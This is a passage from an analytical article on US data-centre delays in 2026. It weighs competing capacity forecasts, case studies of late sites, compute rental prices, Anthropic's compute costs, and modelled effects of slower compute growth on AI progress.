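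On 1 April Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Semafor summarised the article as saying that nearly half of the year's projects "are expected to be delayed or canceled". Tom's Hardware's headline said that half of planned US projects "have been delayed or canceled", as if the forecast had already come true. TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* put cancellation before delay, and Tech4Gamers' headline, *50% Of The AI Data Centers In The US Are Cancelled*, didn't mention delay.

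TechSpot also reported the worldwide figures of 140 projects and 16 gigawatts as American, although Bloomberg's total for the United States was about 12 gigawatts. Sightline had attributed the delays to power constraints and local opposition as well as equipment, but the headlines were mostly about Chinese parts.

In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the forecast, with the same 777 sites, 16 gigawatts due and 5 under construction. It attributed the findings to Currence, which is Sightline's new name, so a reader could easily have thought a second firm had confirmed the first. The construction count was also five months old by then.

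A separate claim about "half" added to the confusion. When Sightline's founders announced the new name in June, Zou and Taylor wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that roughly half of announced US capacity would never be built. Robb (2026) had discussed a similar idea in January in *Why Half of All Planned Mega Data Centers May Never Be Built*. The claim could well be true even if less than half of the 2026 capacity is late, because most announced capacity is for later years and developers have done much less work on it.

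### What the list left out

SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, disputed the headlines on 18 June. Using satellite images, Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction at sites they were building for themselves, not counting what other developers were building to lease out. They infer that Sightline mainly tracked large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to run late.

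They also object that much of the flagged capacity should never have been in a forecast for 2026. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, with 300 megawatts to open that year, but satellite images show no work at the site. Another, Cloudburst, planned a 1.2-gigawatt campus in San Marcos, Texas, with only the first 50 megawatts due in 2026. Some public trackers listed all 1.2 gigawatts for that year, so if the first stage is late, they will overstate the delayed capacity by a factor of 24.

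Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) supports the point about missing sites. It puts 2025 additions in the United States alone at 8.5 gigawatts, well above Sightline's figure of nearly 6 gigawatts for the world. Some of the gap exists because Sightline excludes sites of 50 megawatts or less and those announced before 2024. With those exclusions, its forecast can't be used to determine what share of all new capacity will be late.

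SemiAnalysis's other main evidence is that, over six months, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and by less than 5% for leased ones. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse, but weaker evidence that sites are on time. A forecaster who allowed for delays at the start has no reason to revise the total when those delays happen, and faster work at one site can offset a large delay at another.

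SemiAnalysis sells the dataset it is defending, and the article promotes it throughout. For example, SemiAnalysis says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of 2026, but in June that forecast could only have matched CoreWeave's own guidance. Knuhtsen and colleagues also blame careless forecasts produced with AI tools, but they don't show that Sightline's was one of them. Sightline has a commercial interest too, because it launched its own data-centre product when it changed its name.

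### Several rates of delay from the same ten sites

Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Suppose developers have promised ten sites for 2026, totaling 2,000 megawatts.

| Sites | Number | Total MW | Equipment ordered? | Fully open by the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler campuses | 2 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| Leased sites | 4 | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| Leased site with construction trouble | 1 | 100 | Yes | No, only 25 MW running |
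| Small sites without permits | 2 | 100 | No | No |
| Giant campus | 1 | 800 | No | No |

An analyst could report any of these rates:

| What the analyst counts | Late | Total | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Megawatts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Projects with equipment on order | 1 | 7 | 14% |
| Megawatts at sites with equipment on order | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
| The same, with credit for the 25 MW already running | 75 | 1,100 | 7% |

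The giant campus makes the biggest difference. It is one project in ten but 40% of the megawatts, and it drops out entirely if the analyst counts only projects that have ordered equipment. Missing sites also matter. If hyperscalers were finishing another 1,000 megawatts on schedule without the analyst knowing, the true share of late megawatts would be 33% rather than 50%.

An analyst who measures delays against the latest promised date can miss them. If the developer of the troubled leased site announces in June that it will open in 2027, the analyst will no longer list it for 2026. Many companies make even the latest date hard to track. Wang told Latitude Media that the developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, but that Amazon, Meta and the Stargate project do not share their timelines.

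Leaving out sites without equipment orders excludes any site whose developer had land and a customer but couldn't get a transformer. The shortage delayed these sites, but the method would record no delay. The exclusion is still sensible for forecasting next year's total compute, since sites without orders were never likely to add much to it.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Sites that are well under way can also slip badly. Nebius's planned 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey, which a company called DataOne is building, is one example. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed the first year from public statements and satellite images:

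| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | DataOne aims for 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year |
| June 2025 | DataOne moves the first delivery to August |
| September 2025 | An executive says the 50 MW building is almost ready, but images show cooling units for only 25 MW |
| About October 2025 | The first 25 MW is ready |
| 15 December 2025 | Workers are still installing the next cooling units |
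| January or February 2026 | The full 50 MW is complete, by SemiAnalysis's estimate |

In mid-December the campus therefore had about a quarter of the capacity promised for the end of the year. The 25 megawatts is estimated from the number of cooling units on the roof, since satellite images do not show how much power a building draws.

An executive leading the project wrote on LinkedIn that late deliveries from a few suppliers had stretched the first phase from four months to six. The schedule may also have allowed too little time for installation, since the images show that the outer building went up very quickly and the cooling and electrical systems took much longer. The images can't show whether workers, parts or failed tests slowed the installation.

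The site was still quick by industry standards. Knuhtsen and colleagues put the time to the first 50 megawatts at 10 to 11 months, and they congratulate both companies. But a customer expecting 100 megawatts by New Year was 75 megawatts short.

### Core Scientific in Denton

The Denton campus in Texas, which Core Scientific was converting for CoreWeave, fell behind schedule over several quarters. In late 2024 Core Scientific said it would begin handing over capacity at its CoreWeave sites by the middle of 2025. In its next results, it said it planned to expand Denton by 70 megawatts and aimed to deliver 250 megawatts to CoreWeave by the end of 2025. In its filing for the second quarter of 2025, it reported further delays that pushed work towards the end of the year. A satellite image taken on 29 October showed several buildings with no cooling units, and Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded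 that the company would miss the 250-megawatt target.

Core Scientific named most of the causes. It reported design changes to suit NVIDIA's GB200 systems and permitting problems linked to the expansion, which it said it had resolved with CoreWeave. Later it cited weather and construction. The evidence for these causes is what the company told its investors, but "weather and construction" is vague and doesn't show how many weeks were lost to each. SemiAnalysis also suspects that a transformer exploded and disrupted the supply of equipment. That is an inference, so Denton shouldn't count as a confirmed case of transformer trouble.

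Both sites had a customer and buildings under construction, so they would pass the tests SemiAnalysis uses to separate real projects from doubtful ones. Removing the doubtful projects from a list makes the rate of delay lower and more useful, but some real projects are still late.

### Goldman's 50% to 60%

In an estimate published on 20 May, Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the US capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50% of the capacity scheduled for the next two years. The share falls because developers' dates become less reliable the further ahead they are. The estimate is often shortened to "50% to 60% of planned capacity will arrive on time", which makes figures for two different periods look like a margin of error. The one-year period runs to spring 2027, so neither percentage is a forecast for the calendar year 2026.

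Historically, about 72% of data centres scheduled to open within four quarters did so on time. Delays were therefore already common, but a fall to 60% would raise the late share from 28% to 40%. The comparison is rough because Goldman gives the older figure as a share of data centres and the forecast as a share of capacity.

Goldman attributes some of the missing capacity to duplicate applications, which also inflate the Texas queue. This capacity isn't late in the ordinary sense. If a developer applies for 200 megawatts in each of three places and opens 200 megawatts in one, two-thirds of the capacity in its applications is never built, but the customer still gets everything it wanted. Goldman finds that shortages of equipment and labour are the most common causes of true delays.

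Goldman's article gives 13.6 gigawatts as the additions "scheduled" for 2026. That is almost exactly the sum of the 2.2 gigawatts that opened in the first quarter and the 11.5 that Goldman expected in the other three, after allowing for delays. The 13.6 has therefore probably had the delays taken out already. If Goldman applied its 60% to those three quarters, the original schedule for the year was:

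2.2 GW + (11.5 GW ÷ 0.6) ≈ 21 GW

### What had opened by late 2026

By November Goldman had become more optimistic. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a Goldman note of 24 November as saying that US data-centre capacity and demand had both grown by nearly 30% since the start of the year. Goldman's May figures imply about 45 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025:

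45 GW × 30% ≈ 13.5 GW

On that reading, the United States had added about as much by late November as Goldman had expected for the whole year. This calculation is approximate. A Chinese summary of the same note, CFi.CN's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026), describes the 30% as year-over-year growth in demand, in which case some of that growth came from sites that opened in 2025. CFi.CN also reports that Goldman now expects 18 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026.

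SynMax, which also sells satellite tracking of construction, is more cautious. Its *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* attributes the 21-gigawatt forecast to SemiAnalysis and to Industrial Info Resources, a research firm that supplies SynMax with data. SynMax finds that the land had not been cleared for about 2 of the 21 gigawatts, and that several more gigawatts would have to be built faster than is usual for similar sites.

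| Forecast | Area | New capacity in 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | World, large sites announced since 2024 | 8 to 11 |
| Goldman Sachs, May | United States | About 14 |
| SynMax | United States | 14 to 16 |
| Goldman Sachs, November | United States | 18 |
| SemiAnalysis, according to SynMax | United States | 21 |

If about 21 gigawatts was seriously scheduled for 2026 and between 14 and 18 opens, the shortfall is roughly 15% to 35%. The share that misses its original date may be somewhat higher, because a site that wasn't on the schedule in May can open early and make up for one that is late. An estimate that half is late is too high for the United States as a whole, unless the schedule includes every announced project. Even the lowest US forecast in the table is well above the 8.5 gigawatts added in 2025.

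Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports that Goldman also counted 86 projects cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October, 76 of them directly linked to local opposition. The count doesn't separate cancellations from delays, and we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many projects Goldman was following or their megawatts. It also seems to conflict with Goldman's finding in May that equipment and labour were the usual causes. One possible explanation is that a public fight over zoning is more likely to make the news than a transformer that arrives three months late.

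### 2027 looks worse

The evidence for serious delay is stronger for 2027 than for 2026. In August, Industrial Info Resources expected about 37 gigawatts to open in the United States in 2027, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*, but developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 of them. The median project takes 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a typical site started on 4 August 2026 would open in February 2028. SynMax expects 2027 additions in the low 20s of gigawatts. This is slightly more than the 17 gigawatts on which work had started, which allows for some sites finishing faster than the median.

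Sightline's data support the same conclusion. According to Futurism, only about 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts announced for 2027 were under construction in the spring. That count probably misses some sites, as the count for 2026 did, and in April developers still had time to start a building that would open in late 2027. SynMax's August figure is better evidence because most of that time had passed by then.

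It is too early to tell how much of the capacity planned for 2028 is late. Goldman expects 52 gigawatts that year, and CFi.CN reports that construction has not started on about half of it. A site that takes 18 months to build can start as late as mid-2027 and open in 2028, so a site with no construction today may still be on schedule.

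## Who loses compute, who gains it, and does AI development slow?

The world's supply of AI compute has kept growing very fast despite late data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. That is down from roughly six times in 2023, when developers rushed to buy NVIDIA's new H100. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect buyers waiting for the Rubin generation. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months, is higher partly because it covers the years since 2022 and so includes the 2023 surge.

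Capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, probably because newer chips also have faster memory and connections.

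### Why late sites barely show in the total

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take six. When supply grows this quickly, a further three-month delay can reduce working compute by a quarter.

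Growth soon makes up for such a loss, however. Suppose 16 million H100-equivalents are running and the total should triple in a year, to 48 million, but 30% of the new chips have no finished site:

16 million + (70% × 32 million) = 38.4 million

The total still grows by a factor of 2.4. If it then triples every year, it reaches 48 million about two and a half months late. A customer whose only site is delayed may have no computing power in the meantime.

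Sales figures can also hide delays, because a chip counts as sold even if it sits in a warehouse. The nine-month doubling is good evidence that factories are producing more, but weak evidence about whether data centres open on time.

### Who keeps their place

In a shortage, compute goes mainly to buyers that ordered early or can borrow cheaply. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so it keeps the chips for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Customers that rent by the hour lack this protection. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reported that Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four NVIDIA chips by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Neoclouds that pay more to borrow also have to charge more.

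The largest developers are taking a growing share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Suppose the two companies start with 20 units out of 100 and both trends continue for a year:

| | Start | One year later | Growth |
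|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20 | 80 | 4 times |
| Everyone else | 80 | 220 | 2.75 times |
| World | 100 | 300 | 3 times |

Everyone else's share falls, but they still have almost three times as much compute as before. Most buyers that lose out in this shortage therefore get less compute than they wanted, or pay more for it, but don't end up with less than before.

### What the shortage cost Anthropic

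Anthropic had to pay extra for compute even though it has plenty of money. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue grew 47% to $17.0 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. It attributed the loss mainly to compute bought on short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

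*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives further figures from the filing. Anthropic received $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure. It spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents.

The loss came partly from the short-term contracts and partly from $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the charges and share-based pay, is a better guide to the cost of the shortage. That margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Anthropic again blamed mainly on short-term compute.

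Anthropic does not disclose how much more it paid. If the premium explained the entire four-point fall, it would come to about $680 million:

$5.0 billion − $0.68 billion = $4.32 billion

$5.0 billion ÷ $4.32 billion ≈ 1.16

That would be a premium of 16%. The calculation is rough because Anthropic may also have bought some short-term compute in the previous quarter and because efficiency gains offset part of the extra cost.

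Anthropic did not raise prices to cover these costs. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the two quarters. A smaller developer with the same costs but without Anthropic's $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit would probably have had to raise prices or limit use.

Anthropic hopes to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). But the replacements may arrive after the short-term compute has gone. Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on the first and from March on the second, so Anthropic could lose the capacity between April and the end of May. Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion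 in spending commitments, $213.8 billion is for arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that by September 2027.

### What it costs to rent a chip

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these prices for 28 November. The last column shows each price divided by the chip's total processing performance.

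| Chip | Price per hour | Change in a week | Price per hour for 10,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% | $1.86 |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% | $4.35 |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% | $2.64 |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% | $2.01 |

The H200's price looks oddly high at 2.3 times the H100's. Its better memory could justify a higher price, but probably not one that much higher. These prices are implied rather than taken from actual deals, and the H200's jumped almost 15% in a week, which suggests that it may be based on few observations.

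Published prices for the same chip also depend on how they are measured. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing the transaction price with a later advertised price would show a 29% increase even if neither measure had changed. Nebius's increase and the rise of about 30% in hourly prices that Epoch AI reported for the first months of 2026 are better evidence of scarcity, because rents normally fall as chips age.

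### Universities and smaller countries

There is little evidence on buyers outside the AI industry. The main study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covers more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, using public data. Companies' share of the dataset's computing power rose from about 40% to 80%. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries.

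The article *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, in the newsletter Superintelligence, goes too far in calling the companies' 80% a share of "global compute". The dataset covers only perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and companies and governments may disclose different fractions of their capacity. The study also ended before the shortage of 2026. It shows that universities and governments have lost share, but not that anyone took compute away from them.

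Rental prices give a more direct idea of what a university can afford. A research grant of $1 million would buy:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2.74 ≈ 365,000 H100-hours ≈ 42 chips for a year

At the advertised price, the grant would buy 32 chips. Even at the lower price, it would pay for only about an eighth of DeepSeek's V3 training run. A group with that budget can study and adapt existing models but cannot train a competitive one. A university that buys its own cluster also falls behind, because the largest data centres are growing so quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, a cluster with a hundredth of the largest site's capacity today will have about a ten-thousandth of it in four years.

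Smaller countries face the same prices, and buyers in some of them, such as Malaysia and Brazil, also need a US licence. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much compute these countries have lost as a result.

### When one company's compute goes to another

In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI had built for its own Grok models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now part of SpaceX, ended 2025 with the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100 chips. Colossus 1 held about 300,000 of these, so xAI gave up nearly half of its compute. Anthropic, which had the equivalent of a million or more H100s, gained up to 30%.

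Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the price would be:

$15 billion ÷ (300,000 × 8,760 hours) ≈ $5.71 per H100-equivalent hour

The true figure is lower because the payment also covers part of the second site. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium.

xAI gave up this capacity by choice and was already planning a major expansion of Colossus 2. When a buyer loses compute against its will, someone else can usually take it over if the chips suit many customers, as Google and Meta did with some of the leases Microsoft cancelled in 2025. Chips made for a single market are harder to redirect, as NVIDIA found when it lost its Chinese sales of the H20. A building without electricity is no use to another tenant either.

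Redirected chips also matter less to the buyers that receive them than to the buyer that loses them. If the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong all went elsewhere, they would add about 3% to the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. If they went to China, they would add roughly a third to the country's estimated total.

### How slower compute growth would affect AI

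Compute matters for AI progress partly because developers use it to test ideas as well as to train finished models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how both uses affect progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A 50% time horizon of one hour means an AI agent succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

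The model has two equations. In the first, a model's time horizon *Y* depends on its training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms *A*:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, the speed at which algorithms improve depends on *E*, the compute that researchers use for experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The constant β captures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ captures how much extra experiments help. After a while, algorithmic efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If experimental and training compute also grow at the same rate, then:

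growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 0.454, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The factors multiplying compute growth are constant, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Because growth is exponential, halving the rate means that compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling. The time horizon would then double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

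To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. They compared the result with a continuation of the old trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if extra compute helps less and less | 7 years |

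Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The benefit of more compute seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

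The weakest assumption is that compute alone limits research. If the number of researchers also matters and keeps growing, halving compute growth still lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the model no longer applies if AI systems make large algorithmic discoveries with little extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule out this "software-only singularity" at the start.

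A temporary interruption is much less serious than a lasting slowdown. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, and the developer loses half of its compute once. If growth then continues at the old rate, the developer stays six months behind its original path. If its growth rate halves instead, it falls further behind every year.

### How much can efficiency make up?

The same study implies that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. A developer that loses half its compute could therefore get back to its previous capability in about six and a half months:

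ln 2 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.55 years

The study's 95% range runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, so the same recovery could take from two months to a year. Recovery could also take longer because the developer would have less compute for the experiments that improve its algorithms. A competitor that kept its compute would also benefit from better algorithms, so the first developer would recover its old level without closing the gap.

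Serving existing models is easier to sustain. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a company that lost half its chips could serve the same number of users with an equally good model after about four months. The range probably includes savings from cheaper chips, so adding those separately would count them twice. Users also want newer models and use them more, which takes up much of the saving.

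Better chips help more slowly. They have given about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would take more than two and a half years to double the compute it buys each year.

### Is compute decisive, or do developers adapt?

AI companies' behaviour is good evidence that compute is decisive. Anthropic accepted a lower margin to get more compute immediately, which would make little sense if its researchers could easily get the same gain from better software. Chinese developers also expect the new limits on renting compute to affect them. EconoTimes reports that Z.AI's next model, due in November, may not come out until 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's releases could double to a year or more.

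Evidence since 2024 suggests that developers can adapt to limited compute. On an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when the growth of chip sales had already slowed sharply. Much of the improvement roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Open-weight models also trail closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities, although many of their developers have far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic.

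This record is weaker evidence than it looks. Growth in world chip sales slowed, but OpenAI's compute still grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, so the leading developers were not short of compute when progress sped up. Reasoning models also use a lot of compute to train and run. Developers of open-weight models can learn from methods that richer companies have already tested, but this helps them only while they are behind.

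Developers can also protect their most important work. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training uses about a tenth of research and development compute. On that assumption, a company that lost a fifth of its research compute could still complete its next big training run by cancelling experiments. Its next model might arrive on time, and the effect of the loss would appear later, when the company had fewer new ideas to use. Release schedules are therefore a poor measure of an interruption's effect in the first few months.

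There is stronger evidence that AI developers can adapt to losing compute for months than for years. For now, the leading developers can also adapt by outbidding everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's total, their combined share will rise from 20% to about 80% within five years, leaving little for them to take from others. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $4 trillion in 2029. A late substation or a refused permit would then be much more likely to slow the leading developers.
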